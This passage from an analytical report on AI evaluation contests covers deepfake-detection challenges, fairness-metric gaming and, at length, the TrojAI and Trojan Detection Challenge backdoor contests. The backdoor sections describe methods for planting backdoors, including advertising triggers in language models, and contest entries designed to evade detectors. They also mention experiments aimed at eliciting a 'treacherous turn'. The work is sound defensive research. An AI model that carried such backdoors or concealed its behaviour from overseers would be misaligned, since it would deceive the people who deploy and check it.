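| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

Seferbekov's log loss was 0.198 on the new actor videos and 0.462 higher on the internet videos. Overfitting to the leaderboard would raise the loss on the new actor videos, but even if he had scored a perfect zero on the leaderboard, it could have added no more than 0.198. The kind of video was therefore the main cause of the increase from the leaderboard to the internet videos. NtechLab did best of the five on the actor videos, but it would have scored better on the internet videos by answering "50 per cent" every time.

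The changes in rank are weaker evidence of overfitting than they appear. All five winners had been in the top 2 per cent on the leaderboard, and their overall scores on the final set ranged only from 0.428 to 0.437. With gaps that small, a little luck can reorder the teams.

Some of what the programs had learned still carried over to internet videos, where the best AUROC was 0.734, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Together with a log loss near 0.69, this suggests that the programs ranked the videos moderately well but that their probabilities were far too extreme. Moving every probability closer to 50 per cent would have improved their log loss without changing the ranking.

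Meta's accuracy figure is hard to reconcile with these results. If a program's stated probabilities match how often it is right, a log loss of 0.198 corresponds to an accuracy between 86 and 95 per cent. If Seferbekov's program did that well on the actor videos, its accuracy on the internet videos would have to be 35 to 44 per cent, worse than chance, to give 65 per cent overall. Meta's figure may describe the internet videos alone, or it may be a different measure. In Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), the same number appears as average precision. The log losses are a safer guide to the size of the drop.

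Even the internet half was easier than finding deepfakes on a real platform, because so many of its videos were fake. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fewer than one video in a million on a real platform may be a deepfake. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine videos would then raise about 10,000 false alarms for each fake. When Seferbekov's program was set to catch 90 per cent of the internet fakes in the final set, only 54 per cent of the videos it flagged were fake.

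### The disqualification of All Faces Are Real

Seferbekov came first only after Facebook removed the top two teams in the preliminary standings for using outside data. A team called All Faces Are Real had been leading. The contest's rule, which Synced quotes, allowed external data only if it was available to all participants at no cost and the team posted access to it on the contest forum before the entry deadline.

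The team All Faces Are Real had used Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits, and faces it had collected by hand from YouTube videos. The videos carried a CC-BY licence, which allows anyone to reuse a work, even commercially, with credit to its creator. Facebook objected that some of the team's data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights". By the team's account, Facebook and Kaggle accepted that it had met the external-data rule but said it had broken the rule on the documentation winners had to supply. They asked the team for permission from the individuals in the pictures, which it did not have, and it had no way to identify them.

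The team replied that it had not knowingly broken any rule, and asked why Kaggle had never explained that external data also had to satisfy the stricter documentation rule. Facebook did not change its decision. All Faces Are Real still appears in Meta's final ranking, in seventh place with a log loss of 0.4453. That score could not have led the preliminary standings. Each team could enter two programs for final scoring, so the score probably belongs to the team's other program.

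A lot of money depended on the decision. The first prize was $500,000, according to Packt's *Introducing the competition*, and the rules let a participant claim no more than $10 of expenses in a dispute.

Facebook's concern was reasonable, because a CC-BY licence covers the copyright in a video but does not show that the people in it agreed to anything, or even that the uploader owned the footage. Facebook had hired actors to avoid this problem. It had also announced in *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) that winners would have to open-source their work, so any doubt about the training data would have affected everyone who used their code.

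The organisers handled the rule badly, though. During the contest Seferbekov himself asked on the forum how they would check external data. He also asked about YouTube videos, and nobody answered for three months. Yet Dolhansky and colleagues write that the rules did not allow training on YouTube data, and that Facebook tested for it by putting the logos of YouTube deepfake channels on genuine videos in the final set. A program trained on those channels might have learned to treat the logos as a sign of a fake, and would then flag the genuine videos. The external-data rule that Synced quotes does not mention YouTube, and the entrants who asked about it did not get a clear answer.

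### What a training-data rule must state

The dispute arose because separate rules covered access to data and permission to use it. Facebook's next contests stated both requirements together. DrivenData's *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge* allows external data only if participants hold all necessary rights, licences and permissions. The top entrants must certify this in writing and may have to produce documents.

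This is clearer about who is responsible, but an entrant could still think a CC-BY licence was enough permission. Another standard DrivenData rule allows any free, public data under a licence that does not prohibit commercial use, and gives CC-BY as an example. The YouTube pictures that lost All Faces Are Real the prize would probably have been allowed under that rule. Organisers therefore have to state in the rules whose permission is needed and, where people appear in the data, whether they must have consented.

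A rule on training data also has to cover models that someone else has trained. All five winners of the Deepfake Detection Challenge started from EfficientNet, an image-recognition network already trained on other pictures. A 2025 deepfake contest permits any publicly available foundation model, according to its *Challenge Details*. The IJCAI deepfake workshop's contest that year was stricter and required any team that developed its own proprietary model to publish the specifications and training method during the contest. This requirement stops a company from winning with a private model, but it also makes a team disclose its work to rivals before the prizes are decided.

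If the organiser took the test data from a public collection, the rules must prohibit training on that collection. Otherwise an entrant could train on the test items while obeying a rule that allowed all public data. In Meta's Video Similarity Challenge, DrivenData names YFCC100M as the source of the test videos and prohibits training on it, except for the part supplied to entrants.

The timing of a ruling on training data matters as much as the wording of the rules. Facebook ruled after it knew the scores, so its decision moved the prize from one team to another. An organiser could instead require teams to declare their data sources some weeks before the final scoring, then publish a decision on each source. Teams could also submit a second program trained only on the contest's data, which would count if the organiser later rejected any of the first program's training data.

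Strict rules on training data make entries comparable, but a sponsor who wants the strongest tool also wants entrants to use the best data. The Deepfake Detection Challenge gave entrants videos of actors for training, then tested their programs partly on internet videos. The rules had told entrants to expect real videos, so collecting faces from the internet was an obvious way to prepare, and the preliminary leader had done it. Facebook could release the program that won, but a different program had scored best.

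With a looser rule on training data, the ranking partly measures how well teams gather data. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that supplied only 1,000 training images and allowed any public dataset. The fourth-placed team pooled 377,343 frames from 14 datasets. Besides running separate leagues, an organiser could ask each finalist for a version of its detector trained only on the supplied data. The difference between the finalist's two scores would show how much the extra data contributed.

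### A perfect fairness score for calling everything fake

Detectors of AI-generated faces tend to make more mistakes on people with darker skin. At NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, researchers led by Shu Hu of Purdue University ran a contest for detectors that treat groups equally. *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues), their proposal, describes a training set of about 1.2 million generated faces and 400,000 real ones. Software had labelled each face by gender, age and skin tone. The test images came from a database of political deepfakes that had circulated online. Entrants received these images without labels and scored each one by how likely it was to be fake.

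The organisers treated an image as predicted fake if its score was above 0.5. They then calculated four fairness measures across six groups (men and women with light, medium and dark skin) and ranked the teams by their average place on the four. Under the proposal, a winning detector also had to beat a baseline on a measure of detection performance, such as AUROC. *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* (Hu, 2026) reports that more than 64 teams registered and 11 beat the baseline.

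EIN Presswire's *Fairness or folly?* (2026) reports that the top two teams got near-perfect fairness scores because their programs called every image fake, including all the real faces. Their accuracy was 50 per cent.

An example with two groups shows why the measures reward this. Suppose each group has 100 real and 100 fake images. An honest detector catches 95 fakes in the first group and 90 in the second, and wrongly flags 5 real images in the first and 12 in the second. It classifies 92 per cent of all images correctly.

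| Fairness measure | What it compares between groups | Gap for the honest detector | Gap if every image is called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of images called fake | 1 point | 0 |
| Equalized odds | Share of fakes caught, and share of real images flagged | 5 and 7 points | 0 and 0 |
| Max equalized odds | The larger of those two gaps | 7 points | 0 |
| Overall accuracy equality | Share of images classified correctly | 6 points | 0 |

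Each measure is based only on differences between groups, so a detector that fails every group equally scores better than one that works slightly less well for some. Accuracy equality offers slight protection against this, because a program that calls everything fake has an accuracy in each group equal to that group's share of fakes. If 52 per cent of one group's images and 49 per cent of another's were fake, the program's accuracy would differ by 3 percentage points between them. This may be why the two teams' scores were near-perfect rather than perfect.

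A minimum AUROC does not solve the problem, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. An entrant could halve a good detector's scores and add 0.5. An image that had scored 0.1 would then score 0.55, and one that had scored 0.9 would score 0.95. The order and the AUROC would stay the same, but every image would be above the threshold and the fairness gaps would almost vanish. The minimum was probably also lower than first planned. The proposal's baseline was PG-FDD, which the organisers considered the best existing method overall, but the contest's *Submission Requirements* page gives an older network, Xception.

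The teams may not have done this on purpose. EIN Presswire describes the top-ranked program as scoring several altered copies of each image and keeping the highest score, which tends to push images over a fixed threshold.

The organisers could have prevented the result by measuring detection performance at the same threshold as fairness. Calling everything fake gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so a rule requiring a balanced accuracy clearly above that, or above the baseline's, would have excluded both programs. Plain accuracy would not be a safe substitute, because about 96 per cent of the images in the database described in the proposal were generated.

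Organisers could also set each program's threshold themselves, for example at the point where it wrongly flags 5 per cent of all real images, and then compare the groups. Teams would then gain nothing by shifting their scores upwards. The contest's authors recommend that teams report several trade-offs between fairness and detection performance. That would give readers a fuller picture, but a contest that has to name a winner still needs a minimum standard.

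The scores don't support Hu's further conclusion from the contest, that fairness can improve without training for it directly. Hu attributes the top entry's fairness to careful selection of training data, a combination of networks and the use of altered copies. But if that entry called every image fake, a program with no network could have got the same fairness score, so the score isn't evidence that any of those choices improved fairness.

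### Detectors on newer fakes

The SAFE challenge, held alongside a computer vision conference in 2025, tested detectors on videos from 13 recent generators, including Google's Veo 2. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design than Facebook's. The organisers released no data and ran the detectors without network access. The leaderboard covered six of the generators, and the final set added the other seven. Each detector had to label every video "real" or "generated", and the organisers ranked the detectors by balanced accuracy.

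The best detectors did well on unmodified videos, and Trapeznikov and colleagues were surprised by how well they detected fakes from the added generators. Performance fell noticeably when the organisers compressed, resized or blurred the videos, as often happens to videos shared online. The result on new generators needs some caution because the final set contained the whole leaderboard set, so entrants had already received feedback on part of it. Entrants could also train on any data they liked, and may have used videos from some of the seven generators that the leaderboard left out.

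Hopf and colleagues describe a contest that focused on degraded images of swapped or manipulated faces. The organisers released the test images 24 hours before the deadline and allowed one submission. They then ran the seven best programs on a private set that added one method of faking and two kinds of degradation. The winner's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.922 to 0.917. The score of the team that had led on the released images fell from 0.923 to 0.869, putting it third, and the seventh-placed team's score fell from 0.842 to 0.762. All the images came from a single collection of celebrity videos, so a fairly small change in the test caused these drops.

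Larger changes in the test data still cause larger drops in detector performance. Trapeznikov and colleagues cite Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes from 88 websites in 52 languages. Existing detectors did substantially worse on it than on earlier academic test sets.

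## TrojAI: backdoor detectors run on sequestered models

In TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoors, each test item was a trained neural network, rather than the single image or video that a deepfake detector judges. An entry had to output the probability that the network contained a backdoor. IARPA had in mind a customer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier, cannot see the training data, and wants to check the model before using it.

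TrojAI used the test design of a prize challenge in more than two dozen rounds over about four years, but IARPA paid research groups by contract instead of offering a prize. It invited proposals in May 2019, and IARPA's *TrojAI* lists four prime contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the defence company Peraton, and the research institute SRI International. Several universities worked with them. Anyone else could submit a detector to the same public leaderboard, but Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more outside participation than they got. Most of the strongest teams had the names of contracted groups.

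### One round, step by step

The fourth round, in February 2021, used classifiers of traffic signs. NIST and its partners trained the models on pictures made by placing a sign in front of a street scene. For a backdoored model, they added a coloured polygon to some of the pictures and changed the labels, as in the example of the yellow squares. They often also put polygons on signs that the backdoor was not supposed to affect, and left those labels correct. This stopped the model from simply learning that a polygon means "speed limit".

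NIST then released 1,007 of the models with labels showing which had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept 288 as a test batch and another 288 as a holdout batch.

Each team shared its detector, packaged as a container, with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied the container to a virtual machine with its own graphics processor, cut off network access and ran the detector on the test models. For each model, the detector output the probability that it had a backdoor. The server posted the scores, and the team could submit again roughly 12 hours later.

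A result counted officially only if the detector could also retrain itself on a new collection of similar models. This made the detector more useful to a later customer, whose models would differ from NIST's.

NIST also ran the best detectors on the holdout batch, to see whether repeated submissions had inflated the test scores. TrojAI's official results came from the test batch, on which teams had been receiving scores throughout, whereas a prize challenge would have used the holdout batch to choose the winners. NIST later kept all rounds open to new submissions and ran the holdout batch only when it wanted to check for overfitting. It has also released models from the programme as public benchmark datasets.

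### Cross-entropy and AUROC

NIST initially ranked detectors by cross-entropy, the same measure as the log loss in the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The penalty for each model is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, so an answer of 50 per cent receives a penalty of 0.69. The target in the early rounds was half of that, 0.345. A detector that was equally confident in every answer, and whose confidence matched its accuracy, would have to be right about 89 per cent of the time to reach it.

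Suppose a detector examines five backdoored and five clean models. It classifies nine of them correctly with 99 per cent confidence, but gives a 99 per cent probability of a backdoor to one clean model. The loss is 0.01 for each correct answer and 4.61 for the mistake, so the average is 0.47 and the detector misses the target. If its developers change every 99 per cent to 90 and every 1 per cent to 10, the loss is 0.11 for each correct answer and 2.30 for the mistake. The average drops to 0.33 and the detector passes, although it is no better at telling the models apart. Its AUROC is 0.90 in both cases, counting ties as half.

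Teams soon discovered this and, according to Reese and colleagues, spent significant time adjusting their probabilities. A team that adjusted them poorly could score terribly. In August 2020, one detector from Indiana University had an AUROC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the penalty for guessing.

The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks models, so teams then had no reason to calibrate their probabilities. But a customer checking a single model has no others to rank it against and must rely on the probability itself. In a February 2024 round on malicious network traffic, an ICSI detector had an AUROC of 0.72, which is better than chance, but its cross-entropy of 0.97 was worse than the 0.69 it would have got by giving every model a 50 per cent chance of having a backdoor.

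### From traffic signs to language models

In the image rounds, NIST used both polygons and photographic filters as triggers. It included filters, such as a sepia tone over the whole picture, because many detectors were designed on the assumption that a trigger was a small patch. Some backdoors worked only if the polygon had a certain colour or position. A model could have up to four triggers.

In 2021 the programme moved on to language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, and used words or short phrases as triggers. Rounds on object detection began in 2022. In one example, a model detected every zebra in a group except the one with a patch on it. Other rounds covered classifiers for malicious PDF files, Android apps and network traffic. In 2023 NIST tested game-playing agents that had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The backdoored agents headed into the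 lava after seeing a trigger, which in one round was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares.

The evaluation team also tried to produce a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system behaving well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They trained agents in simple environments that rewarded such a change of behaviour, but none developed it on their own. The team could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training data. Developers could therefore work on detectors using planted examples, but the team had no naturally occurring ones for comparison.

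TrojAI's first round on large language models came in April 2024. Each backdoored model gave a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, which made the backdoors easy to find. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the other two words when given only "mercury". The team later trained models to answer a question correctly and then shift into an advertisement for an invented product. These models made up new advertisements to suit the question, so a detector could not just look for one memorised reply.

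Each round used new hidden models, which guarded against overfitting as a fresh final test set would. NIST also released fewer labelled models over time, to encourage methods that would work on unfamiliar ones. It gave entrants 1,656 labelled models for the sentiment round of March 2021, 48 for the next round on the same task, and 12 for the first round on large language models.

In the fourth round, NIST measured overfitting directly by comparing scores on all three batches. One team's early detectors did very well on the labelled models and poorly on both hidden batches. Its next detector did worse on the labelled models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the target. NIST found no case where a team's test scores were much better than its holdout scores. Teams had overfitted to the released models, but repeated submissions had apparently revealed little about the test batch. This agrees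 with the evidence from Kaggle, though NIST's evidence comes from a few teams in one round.

### Weight analysis

One of the two main approaches is to search a model's weights for traces of a backdoor, without running the model. Researchers at the University of California San Diego give a reason to expect such traces. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label any picture "speed limit". The classifier must then apply that label to a much wider range of pictures than it does any other label. In many common networks, training achieves this by building up unusually large positive weights leading to the "speed limit" output. A detector can therefore add up the weights leading to each output and check whether one total is an outlier.

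Most of the programme's weight-analysis detectors relied on labelled examples instead. ICSI's detector calculates summary statistics for each layer of a network, such as the largest, smallest and average weight. It also calculates singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. It then uses these figures from all the labelled models to train an ordinary classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones. Another detector measures how well each weight separates the two groups on its own, keeps the best 1,000 and combines them using logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes.

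Weight analysis is fast. ICSI's detector checked all the models in the round on PDF files in about ten minutes. But the method needs labelled models to learn from, and in an experiment that kept the dataset and trigger type the same, its accuracy fell as networks got larger. In a large network, a backdoor can be spread over many small changes to the weights. ICSI's researchers caution that differences in network design also affect the comparison between sizes.

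The result is also hard to verify, because the detector flags a model as probably backdoored without producing a trigger that the customer could test.

### Trigger inversion

The other approach is to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, a detector might take clean pictures of stop signs and add a faint patch to all of them. It then adjusts the patch in many small steps, each calculated to make the answer "speed limit" more likely, while keeping the patch as small as possible. The patch must stay small because a large one can fool almost any classifier by covering up the sign. If a small patch works on nearly every picture, the model may well have a backdoor.

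The attacker's chosen label is unknown, so a detector may have to search for a trigger for every label. K-Arm, developed at Purdue University, concentrates on the labels for which the patch is already small or is shrinking quickly, which reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods. Object detection requires a much larger search, since a trigger might affect any object in the picture. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a later tool from the same group, finishes in a few hundred seconds by focusing on the objects whose labels are easiest to change.

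Text is difficult for detectors because they cannot change one word into another in small steps. Purdue's PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a probability for each word in the vocabulary, which it adjusts gradually. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

BAIT, the group's tool for large language models, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. It takes many ordinary prompts and tries each token (a word or piece of a word) as the start of the reply. If the model continues with the same words whatever the prompt, it has probably memorised a planted reply.

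Attackers can also adapt to trigger inversion. Researchers in the programme built GRASP, a method for training backdoors that makes the step-by-step search for a trigger fail while the trigger keeps working.

### Scores by round

The table gives the best AUROCs that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in selected rounds. The teams supplied the figures for their own methods. A dash means no figure is given.

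| Round | Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Traffic-sign classifiers | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Traffic-sign classifiers | – | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Sentiment classifiers | – | 0.94 |
| August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Agents in a lava grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
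| February 2024 | Network-traffic classifiers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models. They include SRI's work on the lava agents in this category, although SRI describes measuring how small changes in what the agent sees affect its choices, not reconstructing a trigger. Seeing lava makes an ordinary agent turn away, but it may not have that effect on a backdoored one.

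BAIT's perfect score on language models comes from the round with only twelve test models. If six had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 tries, so BAIT clearly detected something. But a detector that misjudges one model in ten would get all twelve right 28 per cent of the time. The backdoors in that round also used fixed replies, which BAIT is designed to find. Reese and colleagues describe large language model security as unsolved, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

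### Removing backdoors

In its last year the programme also tested tools that repair models. NIST scored them on "fidelity", which is the share of the trigger's success rate that the repair removed, multiplied by the share of the model's general ability that remained. If a trigger worked 80 per cent of the time before the repair and 20 per cent afterwards, the repair removed three-quarters of its effect. If the model also kept 90 per cent of its score on a knowledge test, the fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. For a clean model, the first share is always set to 1.

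That rule gives a lot of credit to programs that do nothing. Reese and colleagues reproduce the leaderboard for a language-model round with 21 test models, and its averages imply that 12 had backdoors. A program that returned every model unchanged would average 0.43, scoring 0 on those 12 and 1 on the nine clean ones. The best entry scored 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66 per cent of the time on the models it repaired.

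Another entry reduced the trigger's success rate to about 40 per cent, but its models scored only 25 per cent on the knowledge test, the same as random guessing on four-option questions. NIST could have made the results easier to interpret by scoring backdoored and clean models separately and reporting the score for leaving the models unchanged.

### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a small patch that fools a model nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call such patches' underlying weaknesses natural trojans. These weaknesses arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, such as relying on grass to recognise cows. An attacker could exploit the shortcut like a planted trigger.

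In the contest, though, a model with a natural trojan counts as clean, and a detector loses marks for flagging it. Purdue researchers developed a filter called Ex-Ray to avoid these false alarms. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a face classifier mistake Alex for Brian. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of internal values that it can swap between pictures of the two men to make the classifier swap their names. It then finds the corresponding set for pictures of Alex with and without the patch. If the sets are similar, the patch may be adding a feature that resembles one of Brian's, such as his nose, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this filter to an earlier scanner, ABS, improved its accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent.

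Ex-Ray helps a customer who wants to know whether a supplier has tampered with a model. If the customer also wants to know whether an attacker could fool the model, they should be told about triggers that work even though nobody planted them. TrojAI's labels record only whether NIST planted a backdoor, so detectors score better if they ignore those other triggers.

NIST tried to reduce the problem by training accurate models that were hard to fool without a planted trigger. It used 19,264 models in the rounds and released another 28,235 unused ones in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025). Many of the unused models were spares, but some had missed the standards for accuracy or for how reliably the trigger worked. Because of this selection, the scores are weaker evidence about how detectors would do on a less accurate model with an unreliable backdoor.

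### Learning how the organisers make models

A detector trained on NIST's labelled models might learn to recognize NIST's way of making backdoored models rather than features that backdoors share. Testing on the hidden batches cannot reveal this, because NIST made them in the same way. NIST warns on its *Results* page that scores apply only to the dataset in question and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

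NIST trained many models from random weights, but in some rounds it fine-tuned published models, training them a little further. Fine-tuned models stay close to the original, so a detector can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier.

The logistic-regression detector did much worse on some tasks when the models did not share starting weights. On the image classifiers of September 2022, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00, depending on the type of network. Its developers also trained and tested it on models from a separate 2022 contest that had each started from random weights. It scored 1.00 on one task but 0.54 and 0.44 on two others, about the same as guessing. When the developers sorted the weights in each layer by size, which discards their positions, those two scores rose to 0.87 and 0.90, but the scores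 on the September 2022 models fell to between 0.80 and 0.94. The detector had evidently relied partly on the positions of particular weights, which are comparable only between models that start out alike.

This would still be useful in some real cases. An attacker might download a public model, fine-tune it to add a backdoor and upload it under a similar name. A customer could then compare it with the original. If the attacker trained the model from scratch, there would be no original to compare it with.

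The two rounds on object detection also suggest that weight analysis works better when the test models closely resemble the labelled ones. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, which ODSCAN's developers say favoured detectors that learn from labelled models. When the February 2023 round used a wider range of both, the best weight-analysis score fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while trigger inversion's fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

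### Transfer between rounds

NIST tested transfer directly by running the detectors from rounds two, three and four on the models from all three rounds. All three rounds involved image classification, so this was a fairly easy test. The round three detectors from a team at Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on that round's models but poorly on models from the other two. The round four detectors from a team at the contractor Perspecta and Purdue and Rutgers universities transferred better, doing well on models from rounds two and four and reasonably well on those from round three. SRI's round four detectors worked well only on models from that round.

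Reese and colleagues count the Perspecta team's progress as a success for the programme. But by round four, the team had labelled models from rounds two and three. A customer needs a detector that works on models made after it was built, and none of the team's round-three detectors transferred well to round four. NIST measured this with cross-entropy, so poorly calibrated probabilities may account for some of the failure.

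Some later detectors transferred to new models. Without retuning, SRI's method for the lava agents had an AUROC of 0.98 when the organisers placed the lava at random. BAIT got a perfect score on its first attempt at a revised version of the language-model round. In both cases the new models were closely related to the old ones. Transfer between domains was harder, and Reese and colleagues found that a technique that worked on images often failed on language until substantially reworked.

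A detector can also score well overall but usually miss one type of backdoor, and an attacker who knew this would use that type. NIST examined 16 of the better detectors from a May 2021 round on models that find names in text. Their average AUROC was about 0.90, but they were right only 47 per cent of the time on models with one kind of single-word trigger, compared with 90 per cent on the rest.

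NIST had trouble working out which kinds of models were hardest to judge. Detectors did worse on less accurate models in February 2021 but on more accurate ones in September 2022. The settings that NIST could vary in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and it had tested only about 300. NIST also tried running older detectors on the September 2022 models to see how much the field had improved, but they could not open the files because the software library for neural networks had changed. An organiser who wants to compare results over several years would have to keep the old software running or store the models in a format that both old and new detectors can read.

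NIST left round five out of this analysis because teams had solved it immediately and some of the models labelled clean turned out to be poisoned. Organisers who plant the faults themselves therefore still need to check the finished models. They could also have a separate group build the final set, using different training code and different ways of planting backdoors, to test whether detectors have learned more than the organiser's own methods.

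## Open backdoor competitions from 2022 to 2026

TrojAI's test team planted all the backdoors. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, entrants competed at planting backdoors as well as finding them, and the organisers used one team's method to build the final test. Entrants in one later contest had to produce pictures that would help a person recognise a trigger, and those in another had to reconstruct the trigger itself. Entrants in all three contests could download the test models, whereas TrojAI had kept its test models on its own server.

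### The Trojan Detection Challenge

By 2022, detectors often had AUROCs above 0.9 on known types of backdoor. The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge wanted to know whether detectors would also work on backdoors designed to evade them. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*) modified two standard attacks to make them harder to detect, then trained 8,000 image classifiers on tasks such as reading handwritten digits and recognising traffic signs. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes, which totalled $50,000 according to the contest's page on its hosting platform (Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022). The contest attracted 193 teams, 70 of which submitted entries.

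The first round had four tracks. In the detection track, entrants had to estimate how likely each network was to have a backdoor. They received 1,000 labelled networks for training and 2,000 unlabelled ones, half for the leaderboard and half for the final ranking. In the target-label track, every network had a backdoor, and entrants had to name the category that the trigger made the network choose. In the trigger-synthesis track, they had to mark the position and shape of the trigger patch. In the evasive track, they planted the backdoors themselves and tried to hide them from existing detectors.

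The winners of the first three tracks did far better than existing methods. The Trojan Detection Challenge website lists the prizes.

| Track | Prizes for the top three | Winning team | Winning score | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $10,000, $5,000, $2,000 | Exness | AUROC 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Target label | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | HRI | 98.6% correct | 55.7% |
| Trigger synthesis | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | HRI | 28.4% overlap | 6.6% |
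| Evasive trojans (lower is better) | $5,000, $2,000, $1,000 | Di Tang | AUROC 0.493 | 0.739 |
| Final round | $3,000, $1,000, $500 | Di Tang, level with IUB | AUROC 1.00 | 0.603 |

The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true patches, divided by the total area they cover together. A prediction with the right size and shape scores 33 per cent if it is half a width too far to one side, so even the winner usually located the patch only roughly.

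The detection track was too easy to separate the best teams. If half of the 1,000 test networks had backdoors, AUROC is calculated from 250,000 pairs, each with one backdoored and one clean network. The winning team, Exness, ranked about 50 of those pairs wrongly, and the second-placed team, QCRI, about 100. One badly ranked network can account for up to 500 wrong pairs, so a single network may have decided the order of the two teams and $5,000 of prize money.

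Entrants could use as many ordinary images as they liked, but the training-data rule banned them from training extra backdoored networks. The organisers thought extra networks would favour teams with more computing power. To enforce the rule, they relied on entrants' honesty and checked the winners' code. The rule made the contest fairer but also meant every detector learned from the organisers' backdoors, as in TrojAI. Exness won by calculating summary statistics for each layer's weights, much as ICSI's detector did.

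### How the evasive track became a test set

In the evasive track, each team received 200 specifications, each giving a trigger and a target label, and trained a digit classifier to match each one. The backdoor had to work more than 97 per cent of the time. The organisers hid the clean networks they would compare with the entries. Their server ran three detectors on the clean networks and the entries together and recorded the highest AUROC of the three. Standard backdoors scored 0.941 and the organisers' own harder version scored 0.739. The top three teams reduced the score to between 0.493 and 0.542, about the same as guessing. The server also retrained one of the detectors on each team's networks, and it still did no better than chance against the winning entries.

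The scoring rule rewarded attackers for lowering the detectors' AUROCs, even below 0.5. This was a flaw because a defender can reverse the ranking of a detector with an AUROC of 0.2 and get 0.8, so an attacker who wants to hide should aim for 0.5. An entry with AUROCs of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.20 against the three detectors would have beaten one with 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50, although it would have been much easier to detect. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the mistake and say that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own backdoors after allowing for it. Organisers can avoid the problem by counting an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8.

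For the final round, the organisers used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, to train 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them with backdoors. They give no reason for choosing NJUST's method over Di Tang's, which had scored slightly better. The Trojan Detection Challenge rules barred the team whose method the organisers used from winning final-round prizes, because it might have an unfair advantage.

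The three existing detectors scored 0.603, 0.498 and 0.490 on the new networks. Of the teams' own detectors, those from Di Tang and IUB ranked every network correctly, and the one from Exness scored 0.997. A backdoor that escapes all the well-known detectors may therefore still be easy to find with a new one.

The teams building detectors moved last, so the result doesn't show that finding backdoors is easier than hiding them. The attackers had tuned their networks against three detectors they knew about and had no chance to respond to the new ones. A contest that alternated between the two sides for several rounds would be a better test. Mazeika and colleagues also don't specify whether entrants had labelled examples of the new networks. If the entrants had them, the perfect scores show that researchers can quickly build a detector for a new kind of backdoor once they have examples of it,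 which is easier than recognising it the first time. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with five layers.

This design reduces a problem that TrojAI had. The hidden models come from a rival team's method, so a detector gains less from learning the organisers' habits. The rival team was also paid to make the test hard. The organisers still trained the networks themselves, so they could control quality and include matching clean networks. However, the rival team designed its method to beat three particular detectors, so the test was hardest for tools that resembled those three.

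Paying people to hide backdoors also carries a risk, since real attackers could use the winning methods. The organisers argued that small networks limited the danger and that defenders are better off knowing which attacks are possible. This argument is reasonable for digit classifiers, but it would be weaker for a contest on language models that companies use.

### Scoring by human subjects

From September 2023 to March 2024, researchers at MIT ran a contest for tools that help a person work out what a backdoor's trigger is, rather than only estimate whether a model has one. The contest used a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Casper, Li and colleagues had planted 12 backdoors in it for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Four of the triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji. Four were visual styles that covered the whole picture,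 such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects. When a photograph contained a fork, for example, the model labelled it a cicada about 31 per cent of the time.

The researchers had tested nine tools that generate pictures of possible triggers. For each tool, 100 people took a multiple-choice quiz with one question per backdoor. They saw ten of the tool's pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

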